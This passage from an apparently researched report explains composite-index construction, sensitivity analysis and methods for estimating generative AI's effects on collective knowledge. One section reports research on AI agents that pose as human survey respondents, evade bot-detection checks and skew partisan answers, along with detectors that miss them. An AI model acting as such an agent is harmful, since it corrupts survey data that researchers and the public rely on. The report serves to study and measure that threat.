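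| Method | Correlation with the arithmetic mean's ranking |
|---|---|
| Adjusted Mazziotta–Pareto Index | 0.99 |
| Geometric mean | 0.97 |
| Majority ranking | 0.95 |
| Weighted average with unequal weights | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.88 |
| PROMETHEE (graded pairwise comparisons) | 0.75 |
| Data envelopment analysis | 0.56 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.55 |

Thirteen of the 16 alternatives reached at least 0.88. No country moved more than two places between the arithmetic mean, which lets gains fully offset losses, and the minimum, which allows no offsetting. The two unbalanced countries moved furthest, mainly under the two methods that take weights from the data. The country with the worst environmental scores ranked anywhere from first to tenth, but only from sixth to tenth without those two methods.

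How much compensation a method allows was a poor guide to its results. Majority ranking allows none, yet it ranked the country with the worst environment sixth because that country beat many others on the social indicators. The geometric mean scored both unbalanced countries zero, tying them for last place, so the score did not show whether a country had failed on the environment or on people's basic needs.

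The review should give the statistical office little reassurance. Rankings stay stable when most countries are good or bad at most things, and eight of the ten countries in the review were designed that way. The office is comparing two years for one country whose indicators moved in opposite directions, which is the unbalanced case. The researchers say the data are too few and too artificial to show how large the effects are in reality. They recommend using the simplest rule where rankings are stable and asking whether a single score is justified where they are not.

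They also tested the methods against seven conditions for an index of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing. The indicators should make up the concept, as in formative measurement. The index should fall when the same total wellbeing is less equally distributed, and it should count harm that a country causes abroad. Each further loss should take a larger gain to offset. A country should not be able to raise its score by using up what people will need in the future. Extra gains should count for less once people have enough, and no surplus should make up for crossing a critical limit.

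No method met all seven conditions, mostly because builders make the relevant choices before they combine the indicators. An aggregation rule receives one number per indicator and country, so it can't account for inequality or harm abroad unless that number already reflects them. The condition about tomorrow was met least well, and none of the 17 methods integrates it. It may be the most important of the seven for collective knowledge, because a society that lets its shared stock of knowledge shrink would violate it. If that stock is not among the indicators, no value of p will make the index reflect its decline.

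The conditions are value judgements, as the researchers acknowledge, based on a theory of human needs and the view that nature is irreplaceable. The researchers' practical advice is easier to apply to collective knowledge. They accept an ordinary average within a group of close substitutes, such as several ratings of the same news outlets, but want a stricter rule for combining groups.

### Can trust, quality and low hostility replace one another?

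Every rule so far assumes that more trust is better, or at least not worse. The OECD points out that a weighted average also requires preference independence, which means that the trade-off between two indicators doesn't depend on the level of any other. Trust and information quality almost certainly violate this condition, because trust is useful only if the sources deserve it.

For a crude estimate of how much this could matter, suppose that reliable sources are always right, unreliable ones are always wrong, and people believe the same share of everything they read, equal to T. Out of 100 reports, people in the invented country believed 40 in 2022, of which 28 were true and 12 false. In 2026 they believed 46, of which about 27 were true and 19 false. The surplus of true beliefs over false ones fell from 16 to 7.4. The gain in trust softened that fall only slightly. With T still at 40,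 the surplus would have been 6.4, and people would have held about 17 false beliefs instead of 19. More trust increased the surplus only because more than half of what people read was still reliable. If Q fell below 50, each extra point of trust would reduce the surplus. No generalized mean with positive weights can reproduce that reversal, whatever the value of p.

Low hostility does not clearly make up for bad sources either, because people who get along may share the same errors. Hostility also overlaps with trust, since it affects which outlets people believe.

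The evidence that da Silva Vieira and colleagues cite for limited substitution comes from crops, chemical reactions and the wellbeing of individuals. A crop short of one nutrient doesn't grow better with more of another. A society short of reliable reporting is plausibly in a similar position, but a statistical office would need evidence about societies. It could ask people in many countries factual questions with known answers, such as whether unemployment rose last year, and check whether trust goes with more correct answers only where the news is reliable. If so, the weighted average is wrong for these indicators, and the share of correct answers would be a better indicator than trust or the quality of reading.

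## Testing whether the conclusion survives other choices

The statistical office's result has reversed several times, each time after the office changed one choice and kept the others fixed. Changing several choices at once can also reverse a result, so a proper test has to vary them together.

### The procedure

*Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed a four-step method for testing whether a conclusion survives other choices in building the index. Index auditors still use it.

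1. List the points at which another careful builder might have chosen differently, and write down the alternatives at each.
2. Recalculate the index for every combination of alternatives, or for a large random sample if there are too many.
3. Report how far the results spread.
4. Work out how much of the spread each choice causes.

The first three steps are called uncertainty analysis, and the fourth is called sensitivity analysis. The OECD compares sensitivity analysis to an X-ray because it shows the subjective choices an index depends on.

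The OECD tried the method on its worked example, the Technology Achievement Index. For each run, a computer randomly chose a normalization method, a rule for combining indicators, a weighting method, one indicator to leave out (or none), and one of 20 experts whose weights to use. Some combinations, such as z-scores in a geometric mean, make no sense and have to be excluded.

### Twelve versions of the invented index

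The office's case has few enough versions to calculate them all. Suppose the office accepts two sets of goalposts, 0–100 for everything or the narrower ranges (50 to 80 for Q, 20 to 70 for P and T). It also accepts equal, quality-heavy (50, 25 and 25 percent) or trust-heavy (25, 25 and 50 percent) weights on Q, P and T, and either the arithmetic or the geometric mean. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions.

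With the narrower goalposts, trust-heavy weights and the arithmetic mean, the 2022 score is 0.25 × 0.667 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.467. The 2026 score is 0.25 × 0.267 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.52 = 0.477, so the index rises by 0.010. The table gives the change from 2022 to 2026 in every version.

| Goalposts | Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | equal | +0.013 | +0.024 |
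| 0–100 | quality-heavy | −0.020 | −0.008 |
| 0–100 | trust-heavy | +0.025 | +0.034 |
| narrower | equal | −0.027 | −0.038 |
| narrower | quality-heavy | −0.120 | −0.130 |
| narrower | trust-heavy | +0.010 | +0.002 |

The index rises in six versions and falls in the other six. It always falls with quality-heavy weights and always rises with trust-heavy weights. With equal weights, the direction depends on the goalposts.

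The sizes of the changes are harder to compare, because a hundredth of a point corresponds to a larger change in reliable reading on one set of goalposts than on the other. The office therefore does better to analyse only whether the index rose or fell, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0.

### Which choice decides the verdict

The first-order index is the main effect again, with the builder's choices in place of the indicators. It gives the share of the variance in the results that settling one choice would remove, on average:

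Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Y is the result, here 1 or 0, and Xᵢ is the choice. E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result of all the versions that use the same option for that choice.

The index rises in half of the versions, so Var(Y) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The share of versions in which it rises is 0.5 with equal weights, 0 with quality-heavy weights and 1 with trust-heavy weights. These three shares differ from the overall 0.5 by 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so their variance is (0 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.167. Dividing by 0.25 shows that the choice of weights alone accounts for 0.67 of the variance.

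Four of the six versions with the 0–100 goalposts rise, as do two of the six with the narrower ones. Those shares both lie 0.167 from the overall share of 0.5, so their variance is 0.028. Dividing that by the total variance of 0.25 gives a first-order index of 0.11 for the goalposts. Three of six versions rise under either mean, so the first-order index of the averaging rule is 0.

The three figures add up to 0.78. The missing 0.22 comes from weights and goalposts together, since the goalposts matter only when the weights are equal. First-order indices leave out joint effects of this kind, so auditors also calculate a total-effect index. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the office settled every choice except this one:

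STᵢ = E[Var(Y | all choices except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

When only the weights vary, in every case two of the three sets give the same conclusion and the third gives the opposite one. The variance is therefore 2/9, or 0.222, and dividing it by the overall variance of 0.25 gives a total effect of 0.89. When only the goalposts vary, the two sets give different conclusions in two of the six cases, those with equal weights. The variance is 0.25 in those two cases and 0 in the other four, which averages 0.083, so the total effect is 0.083/0.25, or 0.33.

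| Choice | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Goalposts | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Averaging rule | 0 | 0 |

The OECD uses the first-order index to decide which choice to settle first, and the total effect to find choices that a builder can fix at any option without affecting the spread. So the office should debate the weights first and needn't debate the averaging rule. Settling the weights may not settle the verdict, though. The verdict is the same under either the quality-heavy or the trust-heavy set, whatever the other choices, but under equal weights it depends entirely on the goalposts.

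The zero for the averaging rule also holds only for the alternatives on the list. Suppose the office adds a third set of goalposts, with Q running from 20 to 80 and the others from 0 to 100. With these goalposts and equal weights, the arithmetic mean falls and the geometric mean rises. Across the resulting 18 versions, the first-order index of the averaging rule is 0.01, but its total effect is 0.11.

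### Adding survey error

So far the test has treated the data as exact. But with 1,000 people in each year's survey, the rise in trust has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, which comes from the usual 95 percent formula:

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60/1,000 + 0.46 × 0.54/1,000) = 0.043

The measured rise of 6 points could therefore reflect a real rise of about 1.7 to 10.3 points. To see whether this matters, the office can calculate how much trust had to rise for the index to stay level. On the 0–100 scales with equal weights and an arithmetic mean, Q lost 12 points and P gained 10, so trust had to rise by 2. Here are the break-even rises for all 12 versions, in points, taking the 2022 figure of 40 percent as given.

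| Goalposts | Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | equal | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 0–100 | quality-heavy | 14.0 | 8.6 |
| 0–100 | trust-heavy | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| narrower | equal | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| narrower | quality-heavy | 30.0 | over 60 (impossible) |
| narrower | trust-heavy | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Five of these lie between 1.7 and 10.3, so sampling error alone could reverse the conclusion in those versions, including the one behind the press officer's original announcement. Sampling error alone could not reverse the other seven, but three of them show a rise and four show a fall.

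A bigger survey would help only partly. With 4,000 people a year, the margin shrinks to 2.2 points and only two versions remain in doubt, but four of the other ten show a rise and six show a fall. More data can show how trust changed, but it can't determine how much weight trust should get in the index.

The other indicators have errors too. If the gap in feeling between parties varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 30 degrees, the fall in P has a margin of error of about 2.6 degrees. The ratings behind Q may contain mistakes that a larger sample would not fix. In every run, an office with a computer would randomly draw the choices of method as well as all three values within their margins.

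### What audits of published indices found

In the OECD's first analysis of the Technology Achievement Index, covering 23 countries, countries moved an average of almost three places from their published ranks. The rule for combining indicators had the largest first-order index (0.25), followed by the exclusion of an indicator (0.15). Normalization's first-order index was close to zero, and its total effect was only 0.008. This does not necessarily contradict the office's result, because the OECD examined countries' ranks and the office examined a trend. The normalization methods the OECD tried were also probably too similar to change how much each indicator counted.

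The first-order indices added up to only 0.50, so half of the variance came from choices acting jointly, which changing one choice at a time would not have revealed. The OECD then repeated the test on 72 countries with the aggregation rule fixed as a weighted average. The ranks became much more stable, and most of the remaining variation came from the weighting method and the choice of expert. The OECD concluded that a robust index is very unlikely to emerge if its builders disagree about the aggregation rule.

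Researchers have tested trends less than rankings, but one result is close to the office's problem. Seth and McGillivray (2016), in *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, tested whether countries' improvements on the Human Development Index between 1980 and 2013 held under different weights. More than two thirds of the improvements failed to hold under at least one set of weights they considered. An index of trust, hostility and reading quality is unlikely to do better, because the Human Development Index has three parts that most people agree are good, and its builders have decades of practice.

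The most detailed recent audit of an AI index examines the Global Index on Responsible AI. The index weights its three pillars at 60 percent for government policy, 10 percent for the engagement of civil society groups and 30 percent for background conditions such as the rule of law. These weights come from a budget allocation by the index's own team. Adeleke and colleagues recalculated the ranking in 47 ways. Forty-two combine seven normalization methods, three sets of weights (their own, equal and random) and two kinds of average. The other five use only the order of the countries.

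Ranks hardly moved at the top and the bottom. In the middle, some countries moved by dozens of places:

| Country | Published rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 27 | 21 to 33 |
| Israel | 41 | 28 to 52 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| North Macedonia | 58 | 31 to 62 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |
| Belarus | 111 | 102 to 131 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135 |

China's published rank is close to the best in its range, and South Africa's is close to the worst. A likely reason is the weight on government policy, since equal weights would more than triple civil society's share. On the linear versions alone, about a third of the countries moved by more than ten places. Leaving out a single indicator changed the ranks far less. Dropping the most influential one, the share of low-carbon energy, shifted them by a combined 34 places, or about a quarter of a place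 per country.

The builders filled gaps in the data with estimates from similar countries. When they used zeros instead, the ranks of Palestine and of Antigua and Barbuda shifted by ten places or more. They admit that these two ranks may reflect how they filled the gaps more than actual policy.

Geometric averages, especially with equal weights, and a rule that compares countries pair by pair moved ranks most, but the ranges in the table leave them out. Of the 47 versions, the builders used only the 15 with arithmetic averages and linear normalization, then dropped each country's highest and lowest rank, so each published range covers 13 ranks. They argue that these versions respect the index's design and are easier to interpret. That is a fair reason to publish the narrow range, but the wide one should appear beside it, because people will argue about whether a strong policy record can make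 up for a silenced civil society.

The geometric averages in the test penalised low scores only mildly. The builders added 50 to every pillar score before averaging and subtracted 50 afterwards, so that a single zero would not reduce a country's total to zero. A country with 60 on policy, 0 on civil society and 40 on background conditions scores 48 with the weighted arithmetic mean and 45.7 with this version, while an ordinary geometric mean would give it 0.

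### When a stable ranking means little

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) passed its tests much more easily. It scores 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems will one day have feelings. Its six categories have weights of 15 or 20 percent. With equal weights, the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the original. A geometric mean gave 0.982, and the largest move was Italy's, from 24th to 29th.

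This stability is partly due to how mild the test was. Equal weights are 16.7 percent each, so no category's weight changed by more than 3.3 points, while the policy pillar in the Global Index lost 27 points. Rost also tried a severe change, with 30 percent on each of two categories and 10 percent on each of the rest. The correlation was still 0.957, but 10 of the 31 jurisdictions moved into a different readiness tier. Many positions can change even when the rank correlation is high. When da Silva Vieira and colleagues ranked ten countries by the minimum instead of the arithmetic mean, all ten changed places, although the correlation was still 0.88.

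The other part comes from correlation between the inputs. If Country X beats Country Y on every indicator, no set of positive weights can put Y ahead. The more the indicators agree on the order of the countries, the more pairs are like this, and the less the weights can change the ranking. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, prove a link between the number of comparisons that hold under reweighting and the rank correlation among an index's components. They connect this with redundancy, since some components may add little information. In the Sentience Readiness Index, all 15 correlations between pairs of categories are positive, and a single combination of the six categories accounts for 70.7 percent of the variance.

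Rost reads this as a sign that countries differ in a general readiness. That may be right, but language models produced the first scores in every category, and reviewers then checked and revised them. A model with a good general impression of a country might raise its scores in every category, and the resulting ranking would be just as stable. Independent, blind scoring of the countries would help to tell the two explanations apart, but nobody has done it yet.

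Reweighting also doesn't account for scoring error. When the models scored the same jurisdiction several times, the scores had an average standard deviation of 4.4 points. The Netherlands' scores ranged from 30.4 to 50.3. If the other jurisdictions kept their published scores, the Netherlands would rank 19th with its lowest score and first with its highest. Rost advises readers to rely on the tiers more than on the ranks, but these two scores also fall in different tiers.

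The statistical office could make its own index almost perfectly stable in the same way, by replacing polarization and trust with two more ratings of the outlets people read, from different rating firms. All three indicators would fall together, so every set of weights would show a decline. The index would pass any reweighting test because it no longer covered two thirds of what the office set out to measure.

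### What the tests cannot find

Every recalculation uses the builder's own list of indicators and alternatives, so the spread of results never reveals an error shared by the whole list.

All 12 versions, for example, count more trust as an improvement. If the office decided that trust in largely unreliable news does harm, and reversed the scale for T, all 12 would fall. The decline would then pass the test as robust, even though the same data now give six rises and six falls. Agreement among the versions is therefore no evidence that the office has chosen the right direction for an indicator.

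Recalculating the index also can't reveal a missing dimension. None of the 12 versions includes the shared stock of knowledge, so none can show whether it shrank. Leaving out each indicator in turn, as the OECD did, tests only whether the index depends too heavily on something it contains. No recalculation can show that the chosen indicators together measure "collective knowledge". The OECD says that a related check, regressing the Technology Achievement Index on its own indicators, showed which indicators drove the scores but not whether the scores captured technological achievement.

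The result also depends on which alternatives the office tests. It tested weights that favour quality and weights that favour trust, but none that favour low polarization. If P gets 50 percent of the weight and the other two components get 25 percent each, the index rises under both sets of goalposts and both means. Adding this option gives 16 versions, of which ten rise and six fall. A press officer could now write that most versions show an improvement, although nothing in the country has changed, so the share of versions that rise should not be read as the probability that things improved.

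Published audits have the same gap. The Global Index takes up to 10 percent off the score of a country whose government has used AI in ways the index classes as an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. None of the 47 versions varies the size of that penalty. The penalty also requires public evidence, as Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge, so a government that silences its press may avoid it.

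Nobody has a settled rule for choosing which alternatives to test. Seth (2021), in *Weights, Robustness & Composite Indicators*, prefers testing a range of weights to looking for a better single set, but notes that the field lacks a framework of values for deciding which weights belong in the range. The method he developed with McGillivray starts from an agreed minimum and maximum for each weight. This narrows the dispute over weights and makes it easier to see, but people who disagree about whether trust should count at all will also disagree about its minimum weight.

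Practitioners reply that critics ask too much of these tests. Saisana and colleagues say only that the tests can make an index more transparent and its policy conclusions easier to defend, not that they prove it valid. The OECD adds that they can make disputes less heated, and gives the Environmental Sustainability Index as an example. Critics can also propose alternatives to test. Someone who thinks trust has the wrong sign can ask the office to calculate the index with each sign and see how much the conclusion changes.

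This reply is right about what the tests are for. In the office's case, a few minutes of arithmetic show that the public argument should be about how much weight to give reliable reading relative to trust, and that the choice of mean hardly matters. But the reply depends on builders publishing unfavourable versions as well as favourable ones, and on outsiders having the data to run their own. Rost and the Global Index both publish their scores and scoring materials, so a sceptic can add the missing alternatives. If an office published only the words "robust to reweighting", readers could not check the claim.

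## Separating AI's effect from other causes

Even if the statistical office's index had risen in all twelve versions, the office could not tell whether AI had helped. While the country was adopting chatbots between 2022 and 2026, it may also have held an election, lost some local newspapers and started teaching media literacy in schools.

AI's effect on the index is the difference between the score in 2026 and the score the country would have had in 2026 without AI, or with less of it. Nobody can observe this hypothetical score, called the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it from people, websites or countries that AI reached later or to a smaller degree. A simple before-and-after comparison uses the 2022 score as the counterfactual, which assumes that the score would not have changed without AI.

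The right counterfactual also depends on the decision at hand. A government can't bring back a world without chatbots. If it is considering a cap on AI's accuracy, it needs to know how the index would differ with less accurate AI, which may be very different from the effect of having AI at all.

### The Carnegie workshop's four questions

*Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of a Carnegie Endowment workshop, with sixteen participants, on how to measure these changes. It also reviews 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. More than a third of these expressed fear that AI would undermine democratic decision-making. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine relied on one-off laboratory studies of narrow topics.

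The participants settled on four questions that a credible study has to answer:

1. Which methods can reliably detect AI-generated content?
2. What is the baseline for judging the change?
3. Is the system controlled, like a hospital, or sprawling, like a society?
4. What else influences the system, and how can researchers account for it?

Detecting AI-generated content mattered in six of the workshop's seven scenarios, which ranged from scams to elections. Investigators can look for odd details, run classifiers or check for watermarks, but people can easily fake or remove a watermark.

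For an attitude such as trust, Lai and colleagues want baselines for both the attitude and the sources behind it. A statistical office usually has old surveys of the attitude but no data on its sources. Some of the missing data can't be recovered. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that nobody can now find out how a chatbot would have answered a question last year if nobody asked it then. Their project, AI Watchman, sends chatbots the same questions every week to build a record, but it can't fill in the record for 2023.

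A hospital is a controlled system because it can log each use of AI and link it to the patient's outcome. Society as a whole has no such log, and other causes are harder to rule out. In a disaster, for example, an AI-made false report might keep people at home, but Lai and colleagues note that people also stay because the evacuation order never reached them or they can't afford to leave.

They conclude that researchers have the best chance of separating AI's effect from other causes when people use AI directly and the expected change is specific. An index of collective knowledge is close to the opposite case because it covers a whole society and everything that happens to it, though its separate indicators are more specific.

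### Splitting the change between AI and everything else

With a weighted average, fixed weights and fixed goalposts, AI's effect on the index is the weighted sum of its effects on the indicators:

effect on S = w₁ × (effect on I₁) + … + wₙ × (effect on Iₙ)

So the office can estimate AI's effect on each indicator separately, with whatever method suits it, and combine the results at the end. Here is an invented split of the country's changes, in points on the 0–100 scales, with gains positive:

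| | Due to AI | Due to other causes | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q: reading from reliable sources | −9 | −3 | −12 |
| P: gap in feeling between parties, reversed | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| T: people who trust most news | +3 | +3 | +6 |
| Index (equal weights) | −2.0 | +3.3 | +1.3 |

The index rose by 1.3 points to 54.7 in 2026, but without AI it would have reached 56.7. A press release crediting AI with the improvement would be wrong, because AI lowered the index by 2.0 points.

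With the narrower goalposts, AI's effect is −8.0 points and the effect of other causes is +5.3, so the index falls by 2.7. The choice of goalposts changes whether the index rises or falls, but AI's effect is negative either way. On the 0–100 scales, AI's effect would be positive only if the office gave trust more than three times the weight of reliable reading.

Estimating each effect separately also keeps noisy estimates from obscuring clear ones. Suppose the margins of error for AI's effects are 4 points for Q, 5 for P and 4 for T, and the errors are unrelated. The margin for the index is then √(4² + 5² + 4²)/3 = 2.5 points. The office could be confident that AI had reduced reliable reading (−9 ± 4) but unable to tell whether AI had changed the index (−2.0 ± 2.5).

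If worse reading made people trust the news less, the estimate for T would have to include the effect of the −9 for Q. Separating AI's effects from those of other causes also requires the two to add up within each indicator. If AI-made stories did damage only because an election was under way, there would be no correct way to divide that damage between the two columns.

With a non-linear average, AI's estimated effect also depends on the order in which the office applies the changes. On the geometric mean, the index rises from 0.519 to 0.543. If the office applies AI's changes to the 2022 figures first, AI lowers the index by 0.011. If it applies the other causes first, AI lowers it by 0.014. The results differ because the amount a point of Q adds to the index depends on the levels of P and T. The 0.014 is the counterfactual effect, since it is measured from a 2026 without AI. But the counterfactual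 effects of AI and of the other causes no longer add up to the total change, and to calculate either one the office needs the indicators' levels as well as the effects on them.

### Contributions to public knowledge

The best-studied case is Stack Overflow. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000. But they had already been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, and at that rate they would have fallen by about 3,500 over the same six months.

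*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) gets a better counterfactual by comparing Stack Overflow with four forums that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had trouble getting access to ChatGPT, and two covered mathematics, which early versions of ChatGPT did badly. Relative to these forums, posting on Stack Overflow was down by 15 percent on average over the six months after ChatGPT's release and by 25 percent at the end, the figure that Kallel and El Louadi cite. The researchers regard 25 percent as a lower bound, because some people on the comparison forums surely used ChatGPT as well. Votes on posts hardly changed, and experts cut back about as much as beginners, so the decline was not limited to duplicate questions.

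Causes are harder to separate without a comparison group. Han and colleagues found a growing share of advanced questions on the same site, but they note that this is consistent with code becoming more complex, which could have happened without AI.

Other results suggest that AI can lead people to share more. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) groups Stack Overflow's users by what they did before ChatGPT. Afterward, people who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more, while people who had mostly answered questions answered fewer. The former askers' answers came to resemble AI output more closely, and question askers accepted a smaller share of them. The paper uses an interrupted time series, which assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without ChatGPT, so it can't rule out the effects of other changes at about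 the same time.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 created a natural experiment because it cut off access for some people and not for others. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with developers elsewhere. The ban had no statistically significant effect on how much the Italian developers shared, but after access returned they shared 9.6 percent more than before the ban. The paper suggests that ChatGPT saved them time, some of which they spent helping others. That is possible, but they also had ChatGPT before the ban, so regaining access does not by itself explain the increase.

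### Search and reading

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. Google made them default in the United States in May 2024 and in the European Union only in early 2025. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used the delay to estimate how many visits Wikipedia lost. They matched 499,927 English articles with their German counterparts, whose readers are mostly in Europe.

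| Average monthly visits per article from search engines | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

German visits also fell, although AI Overviews were not a default feature there. The researchers therefore use a method called difference-in-differences, which attributes only the extra English decline to AI Overviews. English visits fell to 0.843 of their earlier level and German visits to 0.892, and 0.843/0.892 = 0.945, a loss of about 5.5 percent. The same calculation against the French edition gives a loss of 4.8 percent.

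The method assumes that English and German visits would have moved in proportion if Google had not introduced the summaries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that the result holds if departures from this pattern after the rollout are up to 40 percent as large as the largest one before it, which is a fairly modest safety margin. The estimate also depends on the comparison edition. Against the Japanese edition, over a shorter period, the estimated loss was 16.5 percent. The estimates cover everyone who searched, but only about 40 percent of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, and Google shows the summaries for only some searches. The loss among people who saw a summary is therefore probably larger.

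Randomized experiments avoid the assumption about trends. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites one in which Google's AI summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38 percent, with no gain in users' satisfaction. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that publishers lost about 7 percent of their traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI systems. Those publishers chose when to block, so something else happening at the same time may have caused the loss, though their traffic showed no unusual trend beforehand.

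Fewer visits don't mean that people learn less. In October and November 2024, the Washington Post randomly assigned readers who searched its site to see either the usual list of articles or the same list under an AI answer. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,561 of these readers and found that those who got AI answers took in 69 percent more information on the topics that most readers had in common. Their reading also covered more topics. This is evidence against the fear that AI leaves people with less in common or narrows what they see. But every answer drew on one newspaper's archive. The researchers also inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited, so the result doesn't show whether the answers were accurate.

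### Polarization, belief and trust

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit's largest political forum in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*. They compared 6.9 million posts and comments from the months around ChatGPT's release with those from the same months a year earlier. Liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, while hostile and toxic language declined.

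An office that tracks issue distance could conclude from this that AI polarizes people, while one that tracks hostility could conclude the reverse. Neither conclusion applies easily to P, because the researchers measured language and P measures feelings. A chatbot can make a comment politer without making its writer fonder of the other party. However, the tone also improved in comments that a detector classed as human-written. The comparison year, unlike 2022, had no midterm elections, but the researchers ran several tests that make this difference an unlikely explanation for the results.

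Most of the evidence on beliefs still comes from short experiments. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) finds that talking to an AI made people believe less misinformation but did not build a lasting skill at recognising it. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), participants' ratings of headlines closely followed ChatGPT's labels, such as "accurate" or "unverified", though how closely varied with their politics. Such labels would help people only when they are correct.

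The size of AI's effect also depends on what it is compared with. Metaxa and Engler cite an experiment in which people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned as much as people who used Google Search. AI's effect on their knowledge was about zero compared with search, but it might have been large compared with not looking anything up. None of this work estimates how AI changes the share of a country's people who trust most news, so the office could not get its +3 for trust from it.

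Experiments on individuals can also miss a loss of shared knowledge, because they compare people who use AI with people who don't while both groups can draw on the same public knowledge. In the knowledge-collapse model, each user gains while the shared stock shrinks for everyone, so such an experiment would find only the gain. Comparisons of whole platforms or countries can detect the shared loss, but there are few to compare, and the number AI has not reached falls each year.

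### AI-written answers in surveys

All these estimates assume that the indicators measure the same thing before and after, but AI can change the instruments as well as society. Both P and T come from surveys, which pollsters often run online.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of questions researchers use to catch careless respondents and simple bots. When Westwood told it to favour one party, it changed its ratings of both parties but still reported its assigned party loyalty. P depends on this kind of answer. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential race, with about 1,600 respondents each, between 10 and 52 AI-generated responses would have changed which candidate was ahead.

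Researchers disagree about whether AI chatbots are answering online surveys on a large scale. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study funded by the survey company Prolific flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but 16 percent of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the result because Prolific hasn't released its detector. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) answer that passing one survey is much easier than keeping up a credible account on a platform that monitors identities and devices. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

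*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful independent test so far of how often AI agents answer online surveys. The researchers first gave their detection tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4 percent failed. On seven online platforms, between 6 and 41 percent of respondents failed, though some of them were probably people who had pasted in text or looked up answers. An agent whose designer knew the tests in advance was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run per survey, and each survey paid $1.

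Estimates of milder AI use differ because they count different things, such as workers or submissions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) matches survey workers' ChatGPT histories with 712,930 of their submissions. Of these workers, 68 percent had ever used ChatGPT on a study, but they used it for only 1 percent of submissions, a share that did not noticeably rise in more than three years.

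Even a small share of AI agents can affect an index. If 10 percent of the office's 2026 respondents were AI agents that always said they trusted the news, trust would appear to rise from 40 to 46 percent without anybody changing their mind. Real agents would not all give the same answer, but more than 10 percent of respondents failed the tests on five of the seven platforms that Zhang and colleagues examined. Agents might distort P in the other direction. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) of the Pew Research Center reports that AI-generated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups. If agents also exaggerated the gap between party supporters, reporting an average of 90 degrees, a 10 percent share of them would make a true gap of 40 degrees look like 45.

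A constant share of fake answers would mostly shift an indicator's level and leave its trend nearly intact, but a growing share could distort the trend. A series that starts in 2022 is exposed to this because it starts with almost no fake answers. Screening helps, but Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that no single method reliably solves the problem. *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that face-to-face interviews, which two long-running American surveys use, avoid the problem almost entirely. They cost far more, so an office might run a small face-to-face survey each year to check the online one.

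### Detectors and raters that change

To track AI-made content directly, an office has to depend on detectors, which get worse as models improve. Suppose the share of false posts written by AI rises from 20 to 30 percent over three years, while the share of them that the detector catches falls from 90 to 60 percent. The office would measure 18 percent both times and report no change.

Wang and colleagues defend their use of detectors partly because their data end three months after ChatGPT's release, when AI text was easier to recognise. Yet the average comment in their sample scored only 28.6 percent for being human-written, although about three quarters of the study period came before ChatGPT. They reasonably rely on changes in the score across millions of comments, but the score itself can't be read as a share of AI text. Newer uses of AI are even harder to detect. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted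 Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detectors could identify answers written entirely by AI, but did little better than chance when an agent had filled in the whole survey. An office can reduce these problems by archiving each year's sample and running every new detector on the old samples too.

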